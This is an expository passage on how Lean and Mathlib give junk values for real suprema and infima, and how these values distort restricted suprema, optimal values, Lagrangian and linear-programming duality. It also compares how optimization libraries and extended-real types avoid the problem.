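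The suprema so far are over a whole type. Authors more often want the supremum of f over some set s. On the reals, Lean's obvious notation for this, `⨆ x ∈ s, f x`, can give the wrong value even when s is nonempty and f is bounded.

### What the restricted notation means

These three expressions are the same in Lean:

```lean
⨆ x ∈ s, f x
⨆ x, ⨆ (h : x ∈ s), f x
iSup (fun x => iSup (fun (h : x ∈ s) => f x))
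```

The short notation abbreviates two nested suprema. The outer one runs over every x in the type, including those outside s, and the inner one runs over the proofs h that x is in s. Lean allows the inner supremum because a proposition is a type whose elements are its proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of a proposition as equal, so a true proposition has exactly one element and a false one has none.

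If x is in s, the inner supremum is the supremum of the single value f(x), which is f(x). If x is outside s, the inner supremum is the supremum of the empty set, which is 0 on the reals. Mathlib has this case distinction as `ciSup_eq_ite`. The whole expression is the supremum of the function g with g(x) = f(x) on s and g(x) = 0 elsewhere.

In a complete lattice, the supremum of the empty set is the least element, which can't affect the outer supremum, so the nested supremum equals the supremum of f on s. On the reals, the supremum of the empty set is 0, which may be larger than every value of f on s.

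Suppose that s is nonempty and that some point lies outside it. The values of g are then the values of f on s, together with 0. If f is bounded above on s and has supremum M there, the least upper bound of these values is max(M, 0). If f is bounded below on s and has infimum m there, the greatest lower bound is min(m, 0). For the interval [1, 2] this gives:

| Expression | Value on paper | Value in Lean |
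|---|---|---|
| `⨆ x ∈ [1,2], x` | 2 | max(2, 0) = 2 |
| `⨅ x ∈ [1,2], x` | 1 | min(1, 0) = 0 |
| `⨆ x ∈ [1,2], -x` | −1 | max(−1, 0) = 0 |
| `⨅ x ∈ [1,2], -x` | −2 | min(−2, 0) = −2 |

In Lean, the interval is `Set.Icc 1 2`. Two of the four values are correct, so the mistake is easy to miss. Someone who uses the notation only for suprema of nonnegative functions may never see a wrong value on a nonempty set where the function is bounded. But for the infimum of a nonnegative function, the notation gives 0 whenever some point lies outside s.

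Mathlib has the formula as a pair of lemmas, for any condition p in place of membership in s:

```lean
cbiSup_eq_of_not_forall : ¬(∀ i, p i) →
    ⨆ (i) (h : p i), f ⟨i, h⟩ = max (iSup f) (sSup ∅)
cbiInf_eq_of_not_forall : ¬(∀ i, p i) →
    ⨅ (i) (h : p i), f ⟨i, h⟩ = min (iInf f) (sInf ∅)
```

Here f is defined only on the i that satisfy p, and `iSup f` is the supremum over those i. The only hypothesis is that some i does not satisfy p. The supremum lemma doesn't require f to be bounded above or any i to satisfy p. If f is unbounded above, both sides equal `sSup ∅` by the convention for unbounded sets. They also equal `sSup ∅` if no i satisfies p.

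If every i satisfies the condition, no value of f is replaced by 0, and the restricted supremum equals `iSup f` (`cbiSup_eq_of_forall`). Excluding a point can therefore raise the supremum. For example, the largest value of f(x) = −1 − x² is −1, at x = 0. Its restricted supremum is −1 over all of ℝ, but 0 over ℝ without the point 7, even though f(7) = −50.

Other conditions behave the same way. The infimum of x over all x > 3, written `⨅ x > (3 : ℝ), x`, is 0. A note in Mathlib's documentation gives a smaller example in the integers, where the supremum of ∅ is also 0. Let b range over true and false, and take the supremum of the constant −1 under the condition that b is true. The inner supremum is −1 for b = true and 0 for b = false, so the outer supremum is 0.

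### A distance that is always zero

The distance from a point x to a set s is the infimum of the distances from x to the points of s. For example, the distance from 5 to the interval [1, 2] is 3. An obvious Lean translation, `⨅ y ∈ s, dist x y`, instead equals 0 for every point x and every set s, in any space with a distance function.

Let g(y) be the distance from x to y if y is in s, and 0 otherwise. The expression is the infimum of g. No value of g is negative, so 0 is a lower bound. Also, g(x) is 0, either because x is in s and its distance to itself is 0, or because x is not in s and g(x) is the junk value 0. So no lower bound exceeds 0, and the infimum is 0.

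The proof in Lean has the same two halves:

```lean
theorem dist_to_set_eq_zero {X : Type*} [MetricSpace X] (x : X) (s : Set X) :
    (⨅ y ∈ s, dist x y) = 0 := by
  apply le_antisymm
  · refine Real.iInf_nonpos' ⟨x, ?_⟩
    by_cases h : x ∈ s <;> simp [h]
  · exact Real.iInf_nonneg fun y => Real.iInf_nonneg fun _ => dist_nonneg
```

`Real.iInf_nonpos'` proves that an infimum is at most 0 if the function is at most 0 at some point, and the proof supplies x as that point. `Real.iInf_nonneg` proves the other inequality, that the infimum is at least 0.

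With this definition, some standard facts about distance become false. A point at distance 0 from a nonempty closed set should belong to the set, but 5 now has distance 0 from [1, 2]. Other facts become trivial. The distances from x and y to the same set differ by at most the distance between x and y, which under the faulty definition reduces to 0 ≤ `dist x y`. An author who checks the definition by proving such facts will find the proofs easy.

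Rémy Degenne had this experience with a different infimum while defining the projective seminorm on a tensor product, as he described in *Bounded supremum on conditionally_complete_lattice*, a thread started by Wieser (2021). A seminorm measures the size of vectors and may give size 0 to nonzero vectors. An element of a tensor product can usually be written as a sum of products in many ways, and its projective seminorm is the infimum of a certain nonnegative quantity over all of them. Degenne wrote this as an infimum over all x that satisfy a condition. Some x always failed the condition and contributed 0, so every element had size 0. He easily proved that his definition was a seminorm, since the zero function is one, and took two hours to see what was wrong. Computing the size of a single element whose size should be 1 would have exposed the error.

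Wieser had opened the thread with a lemma he could not prove, that the maximum of f over a nonempty finite set s equals `⨆ a ∈ s, f a`, and he began to suspect that it was false. It fails for s = {1, 2} and f(a) = −a on the reals, where the maximum is −1 and the restricted supremum is 0. Oliver Nash confirmed the suspicion by proving that, if some point lies outside s, the notation gives the supremum of the set containing `sSup ∅` and the values of f on s. He named the lemma `ohdear`, and Wieser thought it might be worth keeping as a warning. Patrick Massot added that he too sometimes fell into the trap, most recently in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a large project to formalize a theorem of Clausen and Scholze. All three are experienced Mathlib contributors, so inexperience does not explain the mistake.

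When an expression contains the nested form with x ∈ s, Mathlib's display code prints it as `⨆ x ∈ s, f x`, even if the user typed both suprema. A user who checks the displayed expression therefore won't see the inner supremum. Turning off notation with `set_option pp.notation false` makes both visible.

### Why the notation has stayed

After proving that the infimum of x over the set {1} is 0, Loeffler (2024) asked in *sup and inf over sets* why Mathlib defines the notation this way. He had expected the index to run only over the elements of s. Yaël Dillies explained that the notation accepts any condition and handles it the way "for all" does. In Lean, "for all x ∈ s, P(x)" means "for all x, if x ∈ s then P(x)", and the implication is automatically true for points outside s. A supremum over the reals has no such neutral value for those points. Floris van Doorn added that the notation came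 from Lean 3, where repeating the symbol for each condition was basically the only option.

The nested form also has the practical advantage that its conditions are easier to rearrange, as Wieser pointed out in Loeffler's thread. For example, if a supremum is restricted to n with 0 < n and n < 10, one command can swap the two conditions in the nested form, but it fails when the index type consists of the numbers that satisfy both. Wieser first wrote this example with an infimum over the natural numbers. Loeffler replied that this version only proved 0 = 0, because both sides had the junk value 0 instead of 1, the smallest natural number strictly between 0 and 10.

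Johan Commelin thought a correct definition that is hard to use is better than a bad one that is easy to use. Wieser objected that, by this argument, division should return an optional value instead of a number, but he agreed the notation was a "footgun".

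## Optimization problems that are infeasible or unbounded

An optimization problem asks for the smallest or largest value of an objective function over the feasible set, which is the set of points that satisfy certain constraints. In a minimization problem with objective f and feasible set F, the optimal value is the infimum of f over F. A minimizer is a point a in F with f(a) ≤ f(x) for every x in F.

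A minimization problem is infeasible if F is empty, and unbounded if f takes arbitrarily low values on F. Neither kind has a real optimal value. Textbooks usually assign +∞ to an infeasible problem, which is worse than any value a feasible point could achieve, and −∞ to an unbounded one. For maximization problems, the signs are reversed.

A problem can also have a real optimal value but no minimizer. The function eˣ gets arbitrarily close to 0 on ℝ without reaching it, so its infimum is 0, which Lean's real infimum gives correctly.

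Someone who wants the optimal value to be a real number might write these definitions:

```lean
noncomputable def optVal {X : Type*} (f : X → ℝ) (F : Set X) : ℝ :=
  sInf (f '' F)

def IsOptimal {X : Type*} (f : X → ℝ) (F : Set X) (a : X) : Prop :=
  a ∈ F ∧ f a = optVal f F
```

Here `f '' F` is the set of values f(x) with x in F. This is safer than the restricted notation `⨅ x ∈ F, f x`, which would add a 0 for the points outside F. `optVal` is the ordinary optimal value when F is nonempty and f is bounded below on F, and it is 0 when the problem is infeasible or unbounded.

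In ordinary mathematics, a feasible point is a minimizer exactly when its objective value equals the optimal value, so `IsOptimal` appears to define "minimizer".

### False minimizers and impossible constraints

Consider the problem of minimizing x over all of ℝ. It is unbounded, so `optVal` is 0. The point x = 0 is feasible and has objective value 0, so it satisfies `IsOptimal`, although x = −1 does better. The same happens for every objective that is unbounded below and takes the value 0 somewhere:

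```lean
theorem isOptimal_of_eq_zero {X : Type*} {f : X → ℝ} {F : Set X} {a : X}
    (ha : a ∈ F) (h0 : f a = 0) (hf : ¬BddBelow (f '' F)) :
    IsOptimal f F a :=
  ⟨ha, by rw [h0, optVal, Real.sInf_of_not_bddBelow hf]⟩
```

The function x³ − x is unbounded below, so its infimum in Mathlib is 0. If an optimal point is defined as one where the function equals its infimum, then −1, 0 and 1 are all optimal in Lean, even though the function's value at −2 is −6. Any continuous function on ℝ that is unbounded below and positive somewhere equals 0 at some point, so it has an optimal point in Lean but no minimizer.

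Adding a constant to the objective also moves these false minimizers, though it should change only the optimal value. For example, the optimal point of x is 0, and the optimal point of x + 5 is −5.

Some true theorems also become false when stated with `IsOptimal`. For example, if a differentiable function on ℝ has a minimizer, its derivative there is 0. But f(x) = x satisfies `IsOptimal` at 0, where its derivative is 1, so Lean can disprove the `IsOptimal` version of the theorem.

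Adding a constraint that makes a minimization problem infeasible can appear to improve its minimum. For example, the minimum of x subject to x ≥ 1 is 1. If we also require x ≤ 0, the feasible set is empty and `optVal` is 0.

In ordinary mathematics, adding a constraint can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged, because it removes candidates. People who solve hard optimization problems therefore often drop a difficult constraint, solve the easier problem (a relaxation), and use its optimal value as a lower bound for the original. In the example, dropping x ≤ 0 gives a relaxation with value 1, which is not a lower bound for the original problem's value of 0. Mathlib's monotonicity lemma gives the relaxation bound for `optVal` only if the original problem is feasible and the objective is bounded below on the larger feasible set.

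Another standard method splits the feasible set into parts, minimizes over each part, and takes the smallest result. If one part is empty, Mathlib gives it an infimum of 0. When the objective is always positive, the method then returns 0, a value that no feasible point attains. When the true minimum is negative, the 0 does not change the result.

Optimization software avoids the problem by returning a status along with the value, though people can still mislabel the status. *ASTOR* (2026) lists 16 records in a collection of optimization problems whose answer files gave the status "optimal" but no objective value. One describes an advertising plan that is infeasible because its required purchases exceed the budget. Another is unbounded. Solvers sometimes report only "infeasible or unbounded", and *ASTOR* had to switch off part of the solver's preprocessing to find out which it was. A real-valued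 `optVal` is 0 in both cases, as it is for feasible problems whose optimal value is 0.

The simplest repair is to keep `optVal` and add two hypotheses to each theorem, `F.Nonempty` and `BddBelow (f '' F)`. Clason and colleagues take this approach in their library, using hypotheses to exclude Mathlib's junk values. This makes the proofs longer, which they consider unimportant because AI agents write them. But these two hypotheses aren't enough for duality, where the junk values come from other infima and suprema in the statement.

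### Lagrangians and weak duality

Suppose the problem is to minimize f(x) subject to c(x) = 0. Its Lagrangian is the function

L(x, y) = f(x) + y · c(x),

where the number y, called a multiplier, acts as a price for violating the constraint. If x is feasible, then c(x) = 0 and L(x, y) = f(x) for every y. If x is not feasible, a suitable y makes L(x, y) as large as one likes, so the supremum over y is +∞. The infimum over x of the supremum over y is therefore the optimal value of the original problem, which is called the primal.

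The dual problem takes the infimum and supremum in the other order. For each y, let q(y) be the infimum of L(x, y) over all x, feasible or not. The dual's optimal value is the supremum of q(y) over y. This value is often easier to compute because the inner problem no longer includes the constraint.

Weak duality says that the dual value is at most the primal value, so every q(y) is a lower bound for the primal. The proof takes any x₀ and y₀ and compares three numbers:

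inf over x of L(x, y₀) ≤ L(x₀, y₀) ≤ sup over y of L(x₀, y).

Since the left side doesn't depend on x₀ and the right side doesn't depend on y₀, one can take the supremum over y₀ on the left and the infimum over x₀ on the right. *On the quantum Renyi relative entropies and related capacity formulas* (2009) states the inequality for any function on the product of two nonempty sets whose values are real or ±∞.

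On the reals, the first step requires L(x, y₀) to be bounded below in x, and the second requires L(x₀, y) to be bounded above in y. A Lagrangian fails the second condition at every infeasible x, because it enforces the constraint by being unbounded above in y there. Real-valued suprema therefore give the wrong value in almost any problem with a constraint, even one that is feasible and has a minimizer.

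For example, the problem "minimize 1 subject to x = 0" has 0 as its only feasible point and an optimal value of 1. Its Lagrangian is L(x, y) = xy + 1.

| Expression | When | Value in Lean's reals | Value in `EReal` |
|---|---|---|---|
| infimum over x | y = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| infimum over x | y ≠ 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| supremum over y | x = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| supremum over y | x ≠ 0 | 0 | +∞ |
| sup over y of inf over x | | 1 | 1 |
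| inf over x of sup over y | | 0 | 1 |

If y is not 0, xy + 1 takes every real value as x varies, so its infimum over the reals is the junk value 0. The dual function is therefore 1 at y = 0 and 0 elsewhere, and its supremum is 1. Taking the supremum over y first also gives a function that is 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere, but the infimum of this function is 0. Weak duality fails because it would require 1 ≤ 0. In `EReal`, the extended reals, the inner infimum is −∞ when y is not 0 and the inner supremum is +∞ when x is not 0, so both sides are 1.

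Replacing the constant 1 by another number k gives max(k, 0) for the dual and min(k, 0) for the primal, so weak duality holds only for k = 0. Defining the primal value directly, as the infimum of the objective over the feasible set {0}, correctly gives k, but weak duality still fails when k is negative. For k = 1 the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 1, which is true, so someone who tested only this case might think the repair worked. For k = −1 it becomes 0 ≤ −1, which is false, because the dual function has the junk value 0 at every y other than 0, and 0 is not a lower bound for the primal value −1.

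Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) encountered this difference between textbooks and Lean in *Formalization of Optimality Conditions for Smooth Constrained Optimization Problems*. They remark that people often overlook the multipliers for which the infimum is infinite and treat q as real-valued. A Lean function has to return a value even for those multipliers, which a textbook reader silently skips.

Strong duality, the equality of the two optimal values, requires conditions even in ordinary mathematics. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that most convex problems have it and that Slater's condition guarantees it. In a simple form, Slater's condition requires a feasible point that satisfies every inequality constraint strictly. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) takes strong duality to mean that both values are finite and equal. If the optimal values are real-valued, they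 are automatically finite, so only the equation remains to be checked, and it can hold as 0 = 0.

Convex analysis has another form of duality, which breaks in the same way. The convex conjugate of a function f on ℝ is f\*(y), the supremum over x of xy − f(x). *Lectures on optimization* (2026) lets the conjugate take the value +∞ and gives the theorem that conjugating twice returns the original function, if that function is convex and suitably regular. Take f(x) = |x|:

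- On paper, f\*(y) is 0 when |y| ≤ 1 and +∞ otherwise. Conjugating again gives the supremum of xy over −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, which is |x|.
- With real-valued suprema, f\*(y) is 0 when |y| ≤ 1 and also 0 otherwise, because the supremum doesn't exist. The conjugate of the zero function is again zero everywhere, so conjugating |x| twice gives 0.

Mathlib defines the supremum of a set of reals that is unbounded above as 0, so the real-valued conjugate f\*(y) = sup_x (xy − f(x)) of f(x) = |x| is 0 everywhere. It should be +∞ when |y| > 1. Without those infinite values, f can't be recovered from its conjugate, because 2|x| would also have the conjugate 0. The inequality xy ≤ f(x) + f\*(y) also fails, since x = 1 and y = 3 would give 3 ≤ 1 + 0. Testing with x²/2 wouldn't reveal the problem, because its conjugate, y²/2, is finite everywhere.

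### Linear programs and their four cases

A linear program is an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For a matrix A and vectors b and c, linear-programming duality pairs two of them:

- the primal: maximize c·x over all x ≥ 0 with Ax ≤ b;
- the dual: minimize b·y over all y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy ≥ c.

Inequalities between vectors apply to each entry, and Aᵀ is the transpose of A. *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions* (Dvorak and Kolmogorov, 2024) illustrates the pair with a lunch of rice and lentils. A kilogram of rice costs €0.92 and has 27 g of protein and 1,300 kcal. A kilogram of lentils costs €1.75 and has 90 g of protein and 1,150 kcal. The lunch must have at least 30 g of protein and 700 kcal. The cheapest one has 332 g of rice and 234 g of lentils and costs about €0.714.

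This is a minimization problem, like the dual above. Its partner maximizes the total cost of 30 g of protein and 700 kcal by choosing a price for each nutrient, provided that the nutrients in a kilogram of either food cost no more than the food itself. The best prices are about €0.0142 per gram of protein and €0.00041 per kilocalorie. At these prices the required nutrients also cost €0.714.

Weak duality holds because, if x and y are feasible, then c·x ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≤ b·y. Strong duality, the equality of the two optimal values, holds if at least one of the programs is feasible. There are four cases, depending on which programs are feasible, and programs with a single variable can illustrate them all. The primal is then to maximize cx over x ≥ 0 with ax ≤ b, and the dual is to minimize by over y ≥ 0 with ay ≥ c.

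| a, b, c | Primal | Dual | Textbook values | Real `sSup` and `sInf` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | feasible | feasible | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| 0, −1, 0 | infeasible | unbounded | −∞ and −∞ | 0 and 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | unbounded | infeasible | +∞ and +∞ | 0 and 0 |
| 0, −1, 1 | infeasible | infeasible | −∞ and +∞ | 0 and 0 |

In the last row, no x satisfies the primal constraint 0·x ≤ −1, and no y satisfies the dual constraint 0·y ≥ 1. Both problems can also be infeasible when the coefficients are nonzero. For example, maximizing 2x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2 is infeasible because the constraints add up to 0 ≤ −1. The dual is infeasible because it requires y₁ − y₂ to be at least 2 and at most 1.

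Strong duality is false for such pairs on paper, where −∞ and +∞ differ. With real-valued suprema and infima, it becomes a theorem about all linear programs:

```lean
theorem lp_duality {m n : Type*} [Fintype m] [Fintype n]
    (A : Matrix m n ℝ) (b : m → ℝ) (c : n → ℝ) :
    sSup {v | ∃ x : n → ℝ, 0 ≤ x ∧ A.mulVec x ≤ b ∧ v = c ⬝ᵥ x} =
    sInf {v | ∃ y : m → ℝ, 0 ≤ y ∧ c ≤ A.transpose.mulVec y ∧ v = b ⬝ᵥ y}
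```

The statement needs no feasibility hypothesis. If both programs are feasible, the ordinary theorem applies. In the other three cases, both sides are 0.

This statement is harder to catch than a false one because a prover will prove it, and the result looks like a slightly stronger version of a famous theorem. It includes the ordinary theorem for two feasible programs, but a common value of 0 doesn't show whether either program has a solution.

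Even where the equation is true on paper, other forms of duality can fail in Lean. In the third row of the table, x = 5 is feasible for the primal and has objective value 5. Weak duality for individual points would require 5 to be at most the dual's optimal value, which is 0 in Lean.

`lp_duality` also depends on how its author writes the dual. The constraint Aᵀy ≥ c comes from the Lagrangian and restricts y to the multipliers for which the inner supremum is finite. Using the Lagrangian directly, without this constraint, can give a different value in Lean. For example, maximizing x subject to x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0 has value 1. The Lagrangian is x + y(1 − x) = y + (1 − y)x, and its supremum over x ≥ 0 is y when y ≥ 1 and +∞ when y < 1. On paper, the infimum over y ≥ 0 is 1. In Lean's reals, the supremum for y < 1 is 0, so the infimum is 0. The explicit dual, which minimizes y subject to y ≥ 1, has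 value 1 both on paper and in Lean.

Dvorak and Kolmogorov's proof of strong duality shows where feasibility matters. It uses Farkas's lemma: either a system of linear inequalities has a solution, or some combination of them with nonnegative weights gives a contradiction. In the notation used here, they apply the lemma to the system Ax ≤ b, Aᵀy ≥ c and c·x ≥ b·y, with x and y nonnegative. In any solution, x and y are feasible for their respective programs, and c·x = b·y by weak duality.

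If the system has no solution, the lemma provides nonnegative vectors u and v and a number z ≥ 0 with Aᵀu ≥ zc, Av ≤ zb and b·u < c·v. When z is positive, u/z and v/z are feasible points that contradict weak duality. When z = 0, either c·v is positive or b·u is negative. If c·v is positive, one can move any distance from a feasible x in the direction v and stay feasible, and the objective grows without limit, so the dual can't have a feasible point. The case where b·u is negative is similar.

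The argument for z = 0 starts from a feasible point. It therefore does not apply to the infeasible pair with a = 0, b = −1 and c = 1, for which the lemma gives u = v = 1 and z = 0.

### How optimization libraries represent an optimum

Lean's optimization libraries don't use a real-valued `optVal`. They avoid it in different ways, and the choice determines which hypotheses their theorems need.

Li and colleagues contributed their work to Optlib, a Lean library for optimization. *OptProver* (2026), a paper on training an automated prover on optimization problems, describes Optlib as an extension of Mathlib with convex analysis, Lagrangian duality and convergence proofs for algorithms such as gradient descent. In Optlib, a constrained problem consists of a domain, a real-valued objective, and lists of equality and inequality constraints. The definition of its optimal value, `inf_value`, converts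 each objective value to `EReal` and then takes the infimum there. Taking the infimum in the reals first would give the junk value 0 for an infeasible or unbounded problem, and converting that to `EReal` would still give 0.

The dual function also takes values in `EReal`. Its definition uses the restricted notation `⨅ x ∈ p.domain`, which is safe there because points outside the domain contribute +∞. Li and colleagues can therefore state weak duality without assuming feasibility or boundedness. One version assumes only that the multipliers for the inequality constraints are nonnegative. The other compares the optimal values of the primal and dual problems and has no hypotheses. They wrote the primal side as `inf_value` instead of f(x) for a feasible x so that the theorem also covers problems with no feasible x.

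Optlib's problems have real-valued objectives, so the dual function's values must be converted back to the reals. `EReal.toReal` sends both infinite values to 0, so a multiplier whose true value is −∞ would look like a feasible candidate with value 0. Li and colleagues exclude these multipliers from the dual's domain. They don't exclude +∞, but prove that it can't occur if the primal's domain is nonempty. This assumption is mild, because the domain here is the set on which the problem is posed, before any constraints apply. If the domain is empty, the dual function is +∞ everywhere and the conversion makes the dual's objective 0. Weak duality still holds, because the primal value is +∞, but an unconditional theorem that the two values are equal would be false.

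A definition of minimizers that avoids infima can still cause problems. Mathlib's `IsLocalMinOn f s a` means that f(a) ≤ f(x) for all x in s near a, but it doesn't require a to be in s. If s is the interval from 1 to 2 and a = 0, no points of s are near a, so the condition holds for every function f. Li and colleagues therefore also require a to be feasible.

They don't prove strong duality in general and leave Slater's condition to future work. For convex problems without equality constraints, they prove under differentiability assumptions that if a minimizer of the primal and some multipliers together satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, those multipliers solve the dual. These conditions are equations and inequalities that link a minimizer with its multipliers. Because the result assumes that a minimizer exists, it doesn't apply to infeasible or unbounded problems.

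CvxLean, presented in *Verified reductions for optimization* (Bentkamp, Fernández Mir and Avigad, 2023), transforms optimization problems into a form that numerical solvers accept, with a proof that each transformation is correct. Its basic definitions do not include an optimal value. A `Solution` of a minimization problem consists of a point, a proof that the point is feasible, and a proof that its objective value is at most that of every feasible point. The problem of minimizing x over ℝ has no `Solution`, and neither does any infeasible problem. Because the definition does not use infima, the objective can take values in an order that lacks them. But the problem of minimizing eˣ over ℝ also has no `Solution`, although its optimal value is 0.

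This design defines bounds without an infimum. A number b is a lower bound if adding the constraint f(x) < b makes the problem infeasible. Every b is therefore a lower bound for an infeasible problem, which is consistent with an optimal value of +∞.

In CvxLean, Bentkamp and colleagues define a reduction from problem P to problem Q as a function that turns each solution of Q into a solution of P. If Q has no solutions, such a function exists trivially, so every problem reduces to an infeasible one. CvxLean's automatic transformation guarantees a stronger relation, called strong equivalence, which requires a map in each direction that takes feasible points to feasible points without increasing the objective value. So if P is feasible, Q is too, and if P's objective has no lower bound, neither does Q's.

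Other functions' junk values can still change a problem. One of their examples maximizes √(x − y) with the explicit constraint 0 ≤ x − y. Some modeling software treats this constraint as implied by the square root, but in Lean the square root of a negative number is 0, so the problem has to state it. Similarly, without the constraint 0 ≤ x, minimizing √x subject to x ≤ −1 would be feasible in Lean, and x = −1 would be a `Solution` with value 0. In ordinary mathematics this problem has no feasible points, because √x is undefined wherever x ≤ −1.

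Dvorak and Kolmogorov chose a third design, in which the optimum of a linear program records the program's status. They work over any linearly ordered field, which includes the rational numbers, where a bounded set needn't have an infimum. Their `optimum` is a value in the field, one of the infinite values ⊤ and ⊥, or `none`:

| Minimization problem | Real `sInf` | `EReal` `sInf` | Dvorak and Kolmogorov's `optimum` |
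|---|---|---|---|
| infeasible | 0 | ⊤ | ⊤ |
| feasible and unbounded | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| minimum r attained | r | r | r |
| bounded, minimum not attained | the infimum | the infimum | `none` |

The last row shows what the definition would return, but they prove separately that this case doesn't arise for the programs their theorem covers.

Both programs are written as minimizations, so strong duality means that their optima are opposites, such as −6 and 6 or ⊥ and ⊤. The theorem assumes that at least one program is feasible (`P.IsFeasible ∨ P.dualize.IsFeasible`). Without this hypothesis it would be false, because if both programs are infeasible, both optima are ⊤, and the opposite of ⊤ is ⊥. `none` is defined to have no opposite, so the conclusion also implies that both optima exist.

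Dvorak and Kolmogorov also allow infinite coefficients, which can express constraints that must never be broken. If lentils are out of stock, their price becomes ⊤. The cheapest lunch is then 1.11 kg of rice for €1.02, and there is no need to choose a large finite price for lentils, such as €999,999, that might not be high enough. The extended theorem has six further conditions on where infinite coefficients may appear together, and counterexamples show that it fails if any one is missing.

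For general nonlinear problems, `EReal` seems the most convenient choice, since it gives every problem a value and lets weak duality hold without conditions. For linear programs, Dvorak and Kolmogorov's definition is more informative, because a finite optimum comes with a point that attains it. Both designs correctly make strong duality false when the primal and dual are both infeasible, so any attempt to prove it without a feasibility hypothesis fails.

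AI systems now write much of the new formal work in this area, and their checks mainly target other errors. *M2F* (2026) automatically turned the first fifteen sections of Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis*, including conjugates and duality, into a Lean project. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes a system that proves convergence results in Lean and scans the code for unfinished proofs and added axioms. `lp_duality` would pass such a scan because its proof uses neither. *SITA* (2025) scores machine-written formalizations of optimization problems and algorithms out of 100, with 20 points for stating the problem fully and accurately.

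*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) deals more directly with missing hypotheses. It contains 1,000 Lean statements based on textbook exercises in applied mathematics, with optimization modeling and duality as one of six categories. These exercises often rely on assumptions stated elsewhere in the chapter, so the pipeline that formalizes them recovers assumptions such as domain restrictions and convexity before it writes any Lean. It may add an assumption only if the textbook supports it or if the objects in the statement need it to make sense. The feasibility hypothesis for strong duality is a typical example, since a textbook may state it only once, at the start of a chapter. If the pipeline misses it, the real-valued version of the exercise still compiles and has a proof.

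## Extended reals and extended nonnegative reals

Optlib takes its infima in `EReal`, which contains the real numbers, a least element ⊥ (−∞) and a greatest element ⊤ (+∞). Mathlib also has `ENNReal`, written ℝ≥0∞, which contains the nonnegative reals and ⊤. Mathlib uses it for measures and for extended distances, which can be infinite but never negative. Every set in either type has a true supremum and a true infimum, so neither needs a junk value. However, some of the usual laws of arithmetic fail for infinite values, and the standard conversion back to ℝ turns ⊤ into 0.

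### Bounds without side conditions

`EReal` and `ENNReal` are complete lattices, so the two basic rules for suprema in Mathlib have no conditions on the set:

```lean
le_sSup : a ∈ s → a ≤ sSup s
sSup_le : (∀ b ∈ s, b ≤ a) → sSup s ≤ a
```

The corresponding rules for ℝ have extra hypotheses: `le_csSup` also requires s to be bounded above, and `csSup_le` also requires s to be nonempty. In a complete lattice, ⊤ is an upper bound of every set, and ⊥ is the least upper bound of ∅.

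Together, the two rules imply that `sSup s ≤ a` holds exactly when every element of s is at most a (`sSup_le_iff`). On the reals, by contrast, the meaning of this inequality depends on the sign of a. When ℕ is viewed as a set of extended reals, `sSup ℕ ≤ 5` is false because the supremum is ⊤. Similarly, `sSup s = a` holds exactly when a is the least upper bound of s (`isLUB_iff_sSup_eq`), even for a = 0.

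These rules apply only if the elements of the set are extended reals. In the 2023 thread, Nakade asked whether there was an `sSup` with values in `EReal`. But `sSup` always returns an element of the type to which the set's elements belong, so a set of reals has a real supremum. Nakade then suggested the right solution, which is to convert the elements first. For a set s of reals, either of these expressions does so:

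```lean
sSup ((fun x : ℝ => (x : EReal)) '' s)
⨆ x ∈ s, (x : EReal)
```

### Adding one infinity at a time

Mathlib defines `EReal` as `WithBot (WithTop ℝ)`, where `WithTop` adds a greatest element to an order and `WithBot` adds a least element. The greatest element is the correct supremum for sets that are unbounded above, and the least element is the correct supremum for the empty set.

In `WithTop ℝ`, the supremum of a set is ⊤ if the set contains ⊤ or if its finite elements have no finite upper bound. Otherwise, Mathlib takes the supremum of the finite elements in ℝ. The natural numbers therefore have supremum ⊤. But the empty set doesn't contain ⊤ and is bounded above, so Mathlib takes its supremum in ℝ and gets the junk value 0. This justifies Carneiro's caveat in Nakade's thread.

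In `WithTop ℝ`, the empty set correctly has infimum ⊤. By Mathlib's convention, a set without a lower bound has the same infimum as the empty set, so the infimum of 0, −1, −2, … is also ⊤, even though ⊤ is greater than every element of the set. Adding ⊥ corrects this as well.

The nonnegative reals already have a least element, 0, which is the true supremum of the empty set in that type. Adding a top element is therefore enough to form `ENNReal`, which is `WithTop ℝ≥0`. Mathlib similarly defines the extended natural numbers, ℕ∞, as `WithTop ℕ`. The table compares these types, with a dash where a type has no negative numbers.

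| Type | sup ∅ | inf ∅ | sup {0, 1, 2, …} | inf {0, −1, −2, …} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℝ | 0 (junk) | 0 (junk) | 0 (junk) | 0 (junk) |
| `WithTop ℝ` | 0 (junk) | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊤ (junk) |
| `EReal` | ⊥ | ⊤ | ⊤ | ⊥ |
| ℝ≥0 | 0 | 0 (junk) | 0 (junk) | – |
| `ENNReal` | 0 | ⊤ | ⊤ | – |
| ℕ | 0 | 0 (junk) | 0 (junk) | – |
| ℕ∞ | 0 | ⊤ | ⊤ | – |

In the rows for ℝ≥0 and ℕ, the supremum of ∅ is correct but the infimum isn't. Suppose we define the distance between two points of a network as the smallest number of links in a path that joins them. If no path exists, the distance is the infimum of ∅. In ℕ this is 0, the same as the distance from a point to itself, whereas in ℕ∞ it is ⊤.

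Mathlib uses the infimum of ∅ to define division in `ENNReal`. The inverse of a is the infimum of all b with 1 ≤ a · b. For a = 2, these b are the numbers from 1/2 upwards, so the inverse is 1/2. For a = 0, there are no such b because 0 · b is always 0, so the inverse is the infimum of ∅, which is ⊤. The same formula in ℝ≥0 would make the inverse of 0 equal to 0, because the infimum of ∅ is 0 there.

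### Why the restricted notation works here

The notation `⨆ x ∈ s, f x` stands for two nested suprema, and for each x outside s the inner one is the supremum of ∅. On the reals this inner supremum is 0, so the outer supremum is taken over the values of f on s together with an extra 0. In `EReal` the extra value is ⊥, which can't raise the supremum. For the corresponding infimum in `EReal` it is ⊤, which has no effect either.

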